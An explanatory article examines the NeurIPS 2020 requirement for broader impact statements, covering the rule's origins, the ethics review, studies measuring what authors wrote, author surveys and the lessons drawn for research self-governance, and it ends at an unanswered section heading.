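# Lessons from the NeurIPS 2020 broader impact statement requirement

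## What did NeurIPS ask of authors in 2020, and why?

In 2020, the organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) required every paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on the possible social consequences of the research, good and bad. NeurIPS is one of the largest and most prestigious conferences in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. In 2021, new organisers replaced the separate section with a checklist. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected and measured the statements from all 1,898 papers published in 2020. They drew lessons for what they call self-governance, in which a research community sets and enforces its own rules without a law or an outside regulator.

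Computer science conferences serve much the same purpose as journals in other fields. Researchers submit finished papers, other researchers judge them without knowing who wrote them, and the conference publishes those that pass. Researchers' careers depend on getting papers into NeurIPS. It accepted 1,900 of 9,454 submissions in 2020, about one in five, according to *My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* (Jang, 2020).

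According to NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), each reviewer read four to six papers, each area chair oversaw about 20 submissions, and each senior area chair oversaw about seven area chairs. Four program chairs made the final decisions with the senior area chairs. The program chairs also issue the call for papers, which sets the submission requirements, including margin width. A paper that breaks the formatting rules can be rejected without further review. So when the chairs add a sentence to the call, thousands of research teams have to respond within months.

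### The proposal behind the rule

In March 2018, the Future of Computing Academy posted a proposal for using this power to make researchers write about harm. The academy, chaired by the computer scientist Brent Hecht, was a group of younger researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest scientific-computing society. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) republished the text as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something*.

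They complained that computing researchers promote the benefits of their work in papers, grant proposals and press releases but leave out the harms. They compared this to a medical profession that wrote only about what treatments cure and never about their side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and proposals discuss all "reasonable" impacts, both positive and negative, and support the discussion with citations. As a first test of what counted as "reasonable", they proposed that authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

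Under this scheme, reviewers can reject a paper for failing to disclose its harms, but not for the size of those harms. Hecht and colleagues thought that conferences should still publish a paper even if everyone agreed that it would do more harm than good. They wanted researchers who kept choosing such projects to be penalised in hiring and promotion instead. They were stricter about grants, since taxpayers should not have to fund work that hurts them. In one of their invented examples, a paper predicts illness from people's behaviour on social media but never mentions privacy or insurance, and reviewers would reject it for misrepresenting its impacts. Gibney (2018), reporting on the plan that summer, called it controversial and wrote that authors would have to disclose harms or risk rejection. Hecht warned that computer science might otherwise join oil and tobacco among the industries whose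 researchers history judges unfavourably.

Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can foresee how people will use a technology. They answered that authors already make uncertain forecasts when they promise benefits, and that some harms are easy to foresee, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs. This is a good reply to authors who promise benefits, but a weaker one to a theorist who proves a bound and promises nothing. Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, and argued that even this would improve on papers that almost never mentioned a downside.

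### What the rule said

Two years later the NeurIPS program chairs, Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, adopted a milder version. In its *Call For Papers* (2020), which appeared in February, NeurIPS told authors to add a statement on the "potential broader impact" of their research. They had to cover ethical questions and the effects the research might later have on society, and to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes".

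The only reason given in the call was the wish for "a balanced perspective". In a blog post quoted by Ashurst and colleagues, the chairs added that the community's impact was becoming "more and more pervasive", so researchers had to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful applications. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, objected that this left the precise purpose open. The chairs might have wanted to make authors reflect, to anticipate harms, or to catch unethical research. These aims call for different rules. Writing the statement may be enough to make authors reflect, but catching unethical research requires someone to read the statement and act on it.

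NeurIPS limited submissions to eight content pages but let authors put the statement on the additional pages, alongside the references, so it took no space from their results. The chairs also set no limit on its length.

NeurIPS (2020) confirmed in its *FAQ for Authors* that the section was mandatory, but allowed authors to write that a broader impact discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The second condition covers a good deal of machine learning research, such as faster training methods and better ways of compressing models, which have no particular application because they have very many. Hecht and colleagues, by contrast, had wanted even researchers who work on data storage and graphics processors to discuss privacy, since cheap storage and computation had encouraged companies to collect everything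 about their users.

The FAQ also contained wording that authors could copy. The chairs offered a complete statement for theoretical work without foreseeable impact: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For a method or an application, they supplied three sentence openings, one for a potential positive impact, one for harms ("this work may have some negative consequences because"), and one for a caution about what would happen if the system failed. An author could complete these sentences in a few minutes, whereas Hecht and colleagues had asked for a reasoned case with references to earlier work in and outside computing.

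For authors who wanted more help, the chairs linked to the 2018 proposal, a blog post by Hecht with writing advice, a published paper whose ethics section could serve as a model, and a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. The centre describes *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, by Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues, as unofficial and says its authors compiled it to "maximize the chances of success" of the exercise. Carolyn Ashurst is the first author of both the guide and the later study of all the statements. One of the study's four authors had therefore tried to make the requirement work before evaluating it, which is relevant when weighing the study's conclusions.

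The rule was broader than older forms of oversight and came later in the research process. Prunkl and colleagues compare it with institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects before it begins. These boards consider what a study may do to its participants and pay less attention to what others may later do with the results. Funding bodies such as the US National Science Foundation ask about wider effects, but in terms that invite applicants to talk about public benefit. NeurIPS asked almost everyone about later uses, including harmful ones, but authors answered after they had finished the research. An author who found a serious problem while writing the statement could disclose it, and might drop a dataset or hold back some code, but it was too late to choose a different project.

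### Could a statement sink a paper?

The chairs sent mixed signals about whether a paper could be rejected over its broader impact. In the call, NeurIPS warned that a submission could be rejected on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", for instance if its methods or data reinforced unfair bias or if its primary purpose was harm or injury. In the FAQ, the chairs answered "No" when asked whether a paper could be rejected solely because of its broader impact section, but added that reviewers would check whether authors had "adequately addressed" the broader impact. They did not explain what would happen if a reviewer thought the authors had not.

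At first, it was unclear when authors had to include the statement. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told the technology news site VentureBeat in February that statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, so that they would not reveal authors' identities to reviewers. The organizers later told authors, in the FAQ, to include the section in the submission for review, and they asked reviewers a question about it.

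Most of the contradiction goes away once one separates two procedures that NeurIPS introduced in the same year. One was the statement, which authors wrote. The other was an ethics review, in which people with expertise in ethics and machine learning assessed a small number of papers. The review form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) had a separate question for each. Question 11 asked whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, and a reviewer could answer yes, no or only partially. Question 12 asked whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns. Answering yes flagged the paper, which could then go to the ethics reviewers if the area chair agreed. The chairs told technical reviewers to keep their rating independent of the flag. A paper could therefore be rejected because the research was harmful, but was not supposed to be rejected because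 its statement was poor.

Ethics review had some precedent at computing conferences. Prunkl and colleagues recall a 2015 case at SIGCOMM, an ACM conference on computer networks. A research team had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the committee published the paper with a note at the top about its ethical problems.

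According to Prunkl and colleagues, who take their figures from the chairs' account of the process, 13 papers reached the NeurIPS ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on the condition that their authors revise the broader impact section or remove problematic datasets. The other two were presumably accepted unchanged. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four rejections on ethical grounds. The 13 papers were about one in 700 submissions, but this rate does not measure how often reviewers had concerns, because a flagged paper went to the ethics reviewers only if its technical reviews were strong. A technically weak paper with an ethical problem would have received an ordinary rejection, and its authors could have sent it elsewhere without hearing from an ethics reviewer.

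An impact statement could still lead to a paper's rejection through ethics review. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who does not publish at NeurIPS, studied the official documents that December and explained how in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (Hullman, 2020). A reviewer could learn from a candid statement about a danger they would otherwise have missed and flag the paper, and the ethics reviewers could then recommend rejection. The chairs would have kept their promise not to reject a paper solely for its statement, but the authors would have done better not to mention the danger. Because authors usually know more than their reviewers about what could go wrong with their work, Hullman thought it slightly safer for them to keep such knowledge to themselves.

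There were only four such rejections among 9,454 submissions, so the danger turned out to be tiny, but authors could not know that when they submitted in June. The conditional acceptances created some pressure in the opposite direction, because some of those papers had to discuss risks more fully to be published. But that pressure affected only authors whose papers had already been flagged. For nearly everyone else, the care they put into the statement was unlikely to change the outcome.

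### First reactions

Researchers began arguing about the requirement within days of the call. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) collected several of their responses. Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto, expected the policy to "lead to trivialization of important issues", and would have preferred the conference's corporate sponsors to account for their own impact. He also thought such questions should be left to researchers who specialise in them. Joe Redmon, who had co-created a widely known system for detecting objects in images, replied that he had given up computer vision research because of its possible uses. He added that virtually no work on facial recognition would get published if researchers took broader impact seriously. Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute called the rule a step in the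 right direction, because companies bring machine learning research to market so quickly. She attributed some of the alarm to researchers' training, and said her own education had given her no vocabulary for the subject.

Readers of the forum LessWrong were discussing the call by 24 February, under a post by Ofer (2020), *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. One commenter considered the requirement a "small win" that would at worst add some fluff to papers. Another pointed out that machine learning researchers are not trained to analyse social consequences and that, without guidance, they would think of wildly different things. A third invoked Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

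By December the debate had shifted to the ethics review. *Scientific conferences in the business of policing the perceived ethics of technical papers* (2020), a news story that a blog reposted that month, quotes a tweet in which a data scientist called the rejections "alarming" and asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, replied that such critics lacked the humility to admit they had no skills in qualitative work. In a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, saw value in just getting people to think about these issues.

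Littman had told VentureBeat in February that norms for the statements did not exist yet and that he expected them to take form "over the next several conferences", but the separate statement was mandatory only at NeurIPS 2020.

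## What did researchers write in their statements?

The evidence on what authors wrote comes from a single year's papers. Ashurst and colleagues downloaded all 1,898 from the conference's proceedings website and used a program to extract each title and impact statement. They got each paper's main subject area, which its authors had chosen when submitting, from the program chairs. They also recorded the authors' institutions, where each was located, and whether it was in academia or industry. The team released the dataset and code so that others could extend the analysis.

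The dataset leaves out rejected papers, about four-fifths of all submissions. The program chairs reported that about 9% of submissions, or roughly 850 papers, had no impact section. No paper could enter the dataset without one, because NeurIPS required a statement in the final version of every accepted paper. Authors could also revise their statements between acceptance and the final deadline of 22 October, so reviewers may have read different versions from the published ones. For both reasons, the published statements are probably somewhat better than the submitted ones.

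### Who opted out?

The paper template was looser than the FAQ because it let authors answer "not applicable" if they believed that fitted. To count how many declined this way, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt. They read the other 361 statements by hand and labelled 185 of them, 10% of all papers, as opt-outs, meaning statements that in effect decline the task.

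Some statements were hard to classify as opt-outs. One team wrote that its problem dated back to 1933 and that it therefore expected no new impacts that were not "well understood by now". Other authors implied that a statement was not applicable but then mentioned real-world uses, or wrote that their method "brings risk" without elaborating. Ashurst and colleagues found 74 such ambiguous cases and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The total would have been 140 (7%) if they had counted none and 214 (11%) if they had counted all 74, so the headline figure changes little under any reasonable reading of these statements.

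The 60-word cut-off is harder to check, because an author can use more than 60 words to decline. Stanford HCI's *AI Broader Impact Statements*, a web page that demonstrates a text-analysis tool, reproduces ten of the 2020 statements in full. One of them, for a paper on learning better optimisation algorithms from data, said that as "a fundamental technique" it seemed to pose no substantial societal risk. The rest of the statement's roughly 80 words described the technique and the costs it could save, so the cut-off automatically counts it as an attempt.

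Subject area made far more difference than anything else Ashurst and colleagues looked at:

| Subject area | Papers | Opt-outs | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and Optimization together made up 17% of the papers but, by these rates, more than two-fifths of the opt-outs. Given the rule, this is unsurprising, but three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though the FAQ had excused them. The type of institution mattered little by comparison. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers written entirely by academics and 7% for those written entirely in industry, though the industry figure rests on only eight opt-outs. Rates were also similar across North America (9%), Europe (12%) and Asia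 (11%).

### How much did they write?

The mean statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. Without the opt-outs, the mean rises to 184, slightly below the 191-word ethics section in a paper that the FAQ gave as an example. The shortest statements were just two words, "Not applicable".

Ashurst and colleagues use length as a measure of engagement. Yet when they explain why the dataset should not embarrass anyone, they write that statement lengths "do not reveal anything about content or quality". For individual papers the second view is safer, as two examples from Stanford HCI show. A team working on medical images wrote more than 300 words on the labour its method could save doctors, and named no possible harm. Another team, whose method measures how strongly individual pieces of data depend on each other, described both a use and a specific abuse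 in about 100 words, warning that someone could search for the records most closely tied to a private attribute. Average length over hundreds of papers may still loosely follow effort, but nobody has shown how closely.

A single paper can also distort the average for a small group. Ashurst and colleagues broke the Applications category into smaller fields and found a mean of 340 words for natural language processing, compared with 166 for computer vision. The language group had only 35 papers, and one of them contained the longest statement of the year, at 4,337 words. Without that paper, the group's mean would fall to 223, and the mean for the whole Applications category would fall from 203 to about 188. The median for all papers would barely change.

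The long statement was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). To judge the risk of misuse, the researchers monitored forums where people discussed disinformation and computer fraud, and consulted professional threat analysts about state-sponsored groups. They had found few malicious experiments with the previous model, GPT-2, and no successful deployments, but expected malicious users to become more interested as models became more reliable.

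"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model for bias. Given the openings of sentences about 388 occupations, the model was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83% of them. In the text it generated, words such as "terrorism" appeared more often near Islam than near other religions. The paper also estimated that the trained model could generate 100 pages of text using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, although training it took far more computation than training earlier models. The list of contributions credits different people with the threat analysis and the fairness tests, and one person with leading the work on ethical impacts.

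In the reviews NeurIPS published for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), all four reviewers praised the paper's broader impact section. One thought it could make a great NeurIPS paper by itself. Another wanted more of it in the main body, even if some of the experiments had to move to the appendix. A third admired the analysis of bias but claimed no expertise in the subject. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. Its section shows what the rule permitted, but very few teams could assign staff to write one like it. The median length of 138 words is better evidence of what the rule typically produced.

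### Who wrote the statements?

A few institutions account for much of the dataset. Ashurst and colleagues counted 240 papers (13%) with at least one author from Google and 141 (7%) with one from Stanford. Over 28% had at least one author from Google, Stanford, Microsoft, MIT or Berkeley. Academics alone wrote 61% of the papers, industry researchers alone 6%, and mixed teams 32%. Ashurst and colleagues infer that any bias a prolific institution has about which risks to mention can affect the whole collection.

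Two-thirds of the papers (67%) had an author at a North American institution, and 29% had one in Europe. Ashurst and colleagues report 27% for Asia, but they count 551 papers with an author there, which is 29% of the total and about level with Europe. These shares overlap because a paper with authors on two continents counts for both. Only ten papers had an author in South America and only three had one in Africa, so we can learn very little from the statements about which consequences worry researchers in those regions.

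Ashurst and colleagues also compared the United States with China. Statements averaged 182 words in the 795 papers whose authors all worked in the US, and 135 words in 97 papers with Chinese affiliations. Those 97 presumably had no authors elsewhere, since 295 papers had at least one Chinese affiliation. Ashurst and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Attitudes to ethics may differ between the two countries. In China, the government has led work on AI ethics, whereas large American technology companies tend to follow their own codes, and these companies' efforts might produce longer statements, whether in good faith or for show. Language may also matter, because NeurIPS papers must be in English.

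These explanations are all conjecture, because the comparison does not control for subject area or for the authors' command of English. Subject area could explain part of the 47-word gap, since Applications papers averaged 86 words more than Theory papers. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the share of Theory papers would have to be more than 50 percentage points higher among the Chinese papers than among the American ones, and the share of Applications papers lower by the same amount. The GPT-3 paper may also contribute, since it alone adds about five words to the American average if it is among the 795 American papers. The explanation about company codes is particularly hard to assess, because the averages pool companies with universities. Writing in a second language seems the simplest explanation, and if it is correct, the gap is not evidence of how much anyone cared.

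### Did they discuss harms as much as benefits?

Ashurst and colleagues measured valence, meaning whether a statement speaks of consequences as positive or negative, by counting synonyms of "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation" that occurred without a negation. They took the synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The average statement contained 4.6 positive terms, 3.6 negative terms, 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". Positive terms appeared in 90% of statements and negative terms in 80%.

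They call this "a crude proxy", mainly because it misses benefits that authors leave implicit. A sentence saying that a method could help in healthcare surely describes a benefit, but it may contain no synonym of "positive". That error would make the measured tilt towards benefits smaller than the true one. But authors can also describe harms, such as surveillance or lost jobs, without using the word "negative". Machine learning researchers also use both words in technical senses, as in "false positive" or "negative examples".

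The counts may also reflect the conference's instructions, though Ashurst and colleagues did not test this. The sentence openings that NeurIPS suggested in its FAQ contain the words "positive" and "negative", so an author who copied them would use both words before adding any content. Copying adds equally to both counts, so it cannot explain why the positive count is higher. But it does make the 80% figure weaker evidence that four in five authors seriously discussed a harm, because some may only have completed a sentence that the organisers had started for them.

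### What did hand-reading add?

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements closely, labeled what they found and grouped the labels into themes, a method called thematic analysis. They looked at which consequences the papers' authors mentioned, how specific and certain those authors were about them, and what those authors proposed to do.

Efficiency was the most common of the main themes, appearing in 30% of the statements. Bias followed at 24%, robustness and reliability at 21%, privacy at 19%, the environment at 10% and labor at 6%. In a sample of 300, small gaps such as the one between robustness and privacy could be due to chance.

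These results partly agree with a word count that Ashurst and colleagues ran on all 1,898 statements. After setting aside technical vocabulary, they found "privacy" 403 times, "biases" 334 times, "robust" 309 times and "safety" 202 times. But their list of the 30 most frequent words related to society does not include "efficiency", "environment" or "labor". Authors can write about energy bills or job losses in many different words, so no single word has to be frequent. The count is also of occurrences, not papers, so one long statement on bias can add more to it than several short ones. "Bias" also has technical meanings in machine learning.

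The researchers who read the statements by hand could also see how authors arranged benefits and harms. Some authors left out negative consequences or asserted that there were none. Others wrote at length about benefits and added a brief caveat at the end. For example, one statement reproduced by Stanford HCI comes from a paper on self-distillation, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier outputs. The statement describes how the work could make systems in healthcare and driving safer, and acknowledges only in the last few sentences that a poor choice of statistical assumptions could introduce unwanted bias, "potentially causing issues of fairness and privacy". A word count would show that the statement mentions bias, fairness and privacy, but not that it mentions them only briefly at the end.

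Other authors took "impact" to mean impact on their own field. A statement on quantum machine learning, also on the Stanford page, did include a drawback, which was that existing and near-term quantum computers could hardly run the algorithm. This is an engineering limitation, and the statement doesn't discuss society at all.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also examined what researchers recommended for reducing harm, which word lists barely cover. Some proposals were vague. One paper on sequential decisions, with uses in road traffic and markets, called for "suitable measures" to keep such systems safe. A team that had built an image-editing tool went much further. They worried that people would pass off the tool's pictures as real photographs, so they ran an existing detector on the pictures, which caught more than 90% on average. They warned that compression or deliberate attacks could defeat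 the detector, and recommended authenticity certificates, public awareness and regulation as further protection.

Software can now do some of this reading. *Concept Induction* (2024) used the NeurIPS statements to compare LLooM, a tool that uses a language model to propose themes and then match texts to them, with BERTopic, an older program that groups texts and labels each group with keywords. BERTopic found only two groups and put 93.3% of the statements into one of them. Its keywords for the other were "societal, consequences, foreseeable", which nearly match the wording of the ready-made denial in the NeurIPS FAQ, so that group may simply be the statements that copied it.

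LLooM proposed 14 themes, including privacy concerns, energy conservation and the importance of verification, and left 9.3% of the statements unclassified. It was less reliable at matching statements to themes. A human annotator who checked four of the themes agreed with only about 61% of the tool's positive matches. LLooM is therefore useful for finding themes that a word list misses, but not accurate enough to estimate how many authors raised them.

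## Why were many statements thin, and what lessons follow?

Length alone doesn't show whether writing a statement made its authors think or changed anything. To judge what the requirement achieved, Ashurst and colleagues used a framework that Prunkl, Ashurst and others had published in February 2021. It draws on experience with ethics boards, conference committees and research funders, and lists four benefits and six harms that such a requirement might bring.

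| Possible effect | What it would mean | Did Ashurst and colleagues find evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: anticipation | Researchers spot uses and risks early | No |
| Benefit: action | Researchers, companies or governments respond to those risks | No |
| Benefit: reflection and awareness | Authors and readers think more about consequences | Yes |
| Benefit: coordination | The field learns where it agrees and works with outside experts | Yes |
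| Harm: quality deficits | Statements are uninformative, biased or speculative | Yes |
| Harm: trivialisation | Researchers come to think a short statement can cover the ethics of their work | Yes |
| Harm: negative attitudes | Researchers resent the task, or responsible research in general | No |
| Harm: false sense of security | Readers trust statements that understate the risks | No |
| Harm: unintended signalling | Authors conclude that ethics is an add-on, or a job for individuals alone | No |
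| Harm: polarisation | The field splits along political or institutional lines | No |

The evidence that the requirement prompted reflection is mainly that 90% of papers attempted a statement. Counting every attempt as reflection is generous, because an author could make one by completing sentences that NeurIPS had begun. The evidence for coordination is stronger, because hundreds of authors independently raised privacy, fairness and robustness. The statements therefore show which risks the field recognises, though they don't show that the requirement created this agreement.

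Many authors left out harms or discussed only their own field, so it is easy to accept that the statements had quality deficits. It is more doubtful that they show trivialisation. Ashurst and colleagues write only that one "might interpret" the many very short statements this way. Prunkl and colleagues worried about researchers who believe they can fully anticipate the consequences of their work in a paragraph, but someone who writes two words may instead believe that the task is impossible.

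Most of the other effects are hard to detect from the statements. Testing whether authors anticipated harms correctly would require comparing their predictions with the harms that occurred years later. Some authors acted on a risk, such as the team that ran a detector on its own edited images, but they might have done so without the rule. Resentment and polarisation are attitudes, and Ashurst and colleagues recommend studying them through surveys and public discussion.

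### What did authors say about the task?

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, had already run one such survey, reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. They asked researchers how they had approached the statement and what they thought of it. They circulated an anonymous online questionnaire through Slack channels, email lists and social media, and analysed 50 responses, 37 of them (74%) from people who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

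The vast majority of the submitters had spent less than two hours on the statement, and Ashurst and colleagues report that just under half had spent less than one. About 84% had written it without help from anyone but their co-authors. Ashurst and colleagues cite the other 16% as a sign that statements can prompt collaboration, but that is only six of the 37 submitters.

More than 75% of the submitters believed that reviewers had not considered the statements at all, and almost 90% were unclear on how reviewers would assess them. Yet 43% were confident that their own statement met the requirement. Opinions of the requirement varied widely: one respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", while another valued a rule that "forces researchers to reflect".

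The sample was only 37 people, while the conference received more than 9,000 submissions. Even if the sample were random, the true share who had outside help could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 31%. The share who thought reviewers ignored the statements could be between about 60% and 87%, so that majority is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Abuhamad and Rheault's survey sample wasn't random, and they did not compare it with the NeurIPS population. Most of the respondents who spent less than an hour on their statement had a paper accepted, at a conference that rejected four submissions in five. Some may have had better odds because they submitted several papers, but the survey probably also overrepresented successful authors. Theory was one of the two most common subject areas among the submitters, and NeurIPS had allowed theorists to write almost nothing. The survey is good evidence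 that some authors hurried and expected no consequences, but not of how many did.

### Why might authors have written so little?

Prunkl and colleagues had predicted that authors facing a deadline would work on the paper and neglect the statement, especially if the statement barely affected acceptance. The survey fits this prediction. The belief that reviewers ignored statements was not entirely accurate, since the review form had a question about them, but authors decide how much work to do based on what they believe.

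Interviews with academics support this. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of them in AI or related fields. All 20 thought that researchers should consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. They described pressure to publish quickly, and one associate professor said that many researchers treat impact statements as a formality for getting published. However, they did consider consequences when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it. This supports having even a weak rule, because without one some authors might not have considered consequences at all.

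Authors may also have reasons to leave out the most serious harms. Prunkl and colleagues point out that companies want to protect commercial interests and avoid legal liability, so their researchers may write about minor risks instead. Many academics wrote their papers with industry colleagues, which could extend this pressure to universities. Ashurst and colleagues wrote in their 2021 preprint that many academics "are likely to be affected by industry incentives", but changed this to "might be affected" in the published version. The weaker wording is right, because the dataset contains nothing about motives, and teams wholly from industry opted out slightly less often than academic ones.

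*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) provides more direct evidence of such pressure. It is based partly on interviews with 25 current and former industry researchers. One junior researcher worried that people under 18 would misuse a face-swapping algorithm but kept quiet so as not to be a "buzz killer" when the manager was excited. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising harms with managers. Many thought that product teams should deal with harms, partly because researchers often do not know how the company will use their work.

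These interviews took place in 2023 and included no matching group of academics, so they show that the pressure exists in some companies but not how much it shaped the NeurIPS statements. Academics can play down harm without an employer's encouragement. Several people Do and colleagues interviewed assumed that well-intentioned research was unlikely to do damage.

Some authors may simply have misunderstood the task. Besides those who discussed only technical effects on their own field, Ashurst and colleagues found several other readings:

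- Some asked only whether their work created *new* social impacts, which excuses a paper that makes an existing problem worse.
- One team considered immediate impacts, within about the next six months. Few theoretical results would have any social effect that soon.
- Others wrote about reproducibility, which concerns whether other researchers can repeat the results.

Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some authors confused the statement with the impact sections of grant applications, which mostly concern benefits. This is possible, but NeurIPS explicitly asked for negative outcomes too in its call for papers. Computer scientists were also used to promoting their work in papers, so habit would explain the focus on benefits even without any confusion.

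An older experiment provides stronger evidence that researchers need guidance. Prunkl and colleagues recount that a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects, along with any ethical concerns. Because the funder asked explicitly about risks, nobody could have thought it wanted only benefits. Yet very few applicants addressed environmental impacts, none addressed future social impacts, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, these applicants said they lacked guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger impacts had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

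For general methods, guidance may not be enough. A faster training algorithm could be used in a hospital scanner or a surveillance camera, and its inventors may know little about either. Prunkl and colleagues note that even social scientists and ethicists who specialise in forecasting impacts find it difficult. The high opt-out rates in Theory and Optimization are consistent with this difficulty. But NeurIPS had also excused very theoretical work, so the rates don't show whether authors opted out because they found the task too hard or because they were allowed to.

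Rewards should help if authors could have written good statements but had no reason to, but if they lacked the knowledge, rewards may produce longer statements that are no better informed. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Hullman (2024) thinks both problems are real. She finds it contradictory to hold that consequences are hard to see and need careful reflection while expecting people who have never considered them to describe them well.

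### How well does the evidence support the three lessons?

Ashurst and colleagues drew their lessons about incentives, guidance and open deliberation from one year of statements, with no comparison group working under a different rule and no measure of quality. Any of the causes above could have produced short, positive statements, and several probably acted together. The closest comparison is with the following year, when the statement became optional. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found statements in 32.9% of that year's papers. But NeurIPS changed its guidance and its ethics review at the same time. A reader of Hullman's post suggested a cleaner test, in which the conference would exempt a random half of papers and see whether their effects seemed any worse a year later.

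The lesson about incentives has the most support. NeurIPS set no standard of quality for the statements, and Ashurst and colleagues conclude that in many ways the process "incentivised minimal engagement". The survey and the interviews both suggest that authors noticed this. A conference that wants effort should probably reward it, and Prunkl and colleagues propose several ways, including prizes, citations of good statements, and serious reviews of the statements.

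However, incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because some authors wrote careful statements under the same rule as everyone else. The evidence also does not show which reward would work. If reviewers could reject a paper for a poor statement, authors would take more care over it, but they might also become more guarded about what they admitted. Better statements would not necessarily mean better research either. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined 446 resubmissions after an ethics flag at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and found that authors left the criticised methods and procedures unchanged in 83% of them.

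Authors interpreted the task in many different ways, and Ashurst and colleagues reason from this that NeurIPS had not given clear guidance. They recommend separating three things that the 2020 rule combined: reproducibility, the protection of people who take part in a study or whose data it uses, and the later effects of the research on society. This is sensible whatever caused the thin statements, since authors cannot meet an expectation that the conference has not settled. When asked what would have been most useful, 92% of the survey's respondents chose examples of statements.

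It is less certain that clearer instructions would have improved the statements. Some authors closely followed the four bullet points in the paper template. Ashurst and colleagues take this as proof that guidance matters, but it also illustrates Prunkl and colleagues' earlier warning that over-prescriptive guidance leads to boilerplate. One survey respondent expected statements to become "pro forma with time" because authors could look at earlier papers for "inspiration". The examples that nearly everyone wanted could therefore have made the statements more alike without making them more thoughtful. Ashurst and colleagues also say that unofficial guides gave researchers some extra help, but they did not measure how many authors used them.

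The last lesson combines transparency with constructive deliberation, which means open discussion among researchers, outside experts and the people whom the technology affects. The survey directly supports transparency, since so few submitters knew how reviewers would assess their statements. NeurIPS could have fixed this by explaining the procedure. The support for deliberation is less direct. Ashurst and colleagues infer from the variety of statements and reactions that the field had not agreed on the purpose of the rule, and so should keep discussing it. The survey did find some disagreement, as 56% of respondents rejected "broader impact" as the right framing and 44% accepted it. But discussion may leave people just as divided, and nothing in the 2020 data indicates that it improves statements. The case for deliberation rests more on legitimacy, because researchers are more likely to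 accept a rule if they had a say in it.

Ashurst and colleagues wrote that one year could not show the requirement's full potential, because good examples, guidance and incentives take time to develop. This is fair, but we also can't assume from one year that a second or third would have been better. Authors might have learned to think about consequences, or just which sentences satisfied reviewers.

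### Should the discussion have its own section?

The separate section in 2020 took no space from results and made the statements easy to find, so researchers could collect all of them. But a section after the main text can look like an afterthought. Prunkl and colleagues note that Britain's national research funder removed the separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project. Authors who discuss consequences in the main text may connect them more closely to their technical choices, but the discussion then competes with experiments and proofs for space.

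Hullman proposes discussing broader impacts in the related work section, where authors explain how their paper builds on earlier research. They would cite existing criticism of similar technology and add their own thoughts only where that criticism left a gap. Researchers often write this section early, so a few might notice a problem while they could still change the project. They also already expect reviewers to complain about missing citations. A reader objected that authors would copy the same few critiques from paper to paper, whatever their quality, and that boilerplate with citations is worse than boilerplate without them. Hullman was less pessimistic, and told another reader that an experiment could test whether authors write better statements, and find them easier to write, as part of related work.

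## What replaced the statement, and do later studies bear out the lessons?

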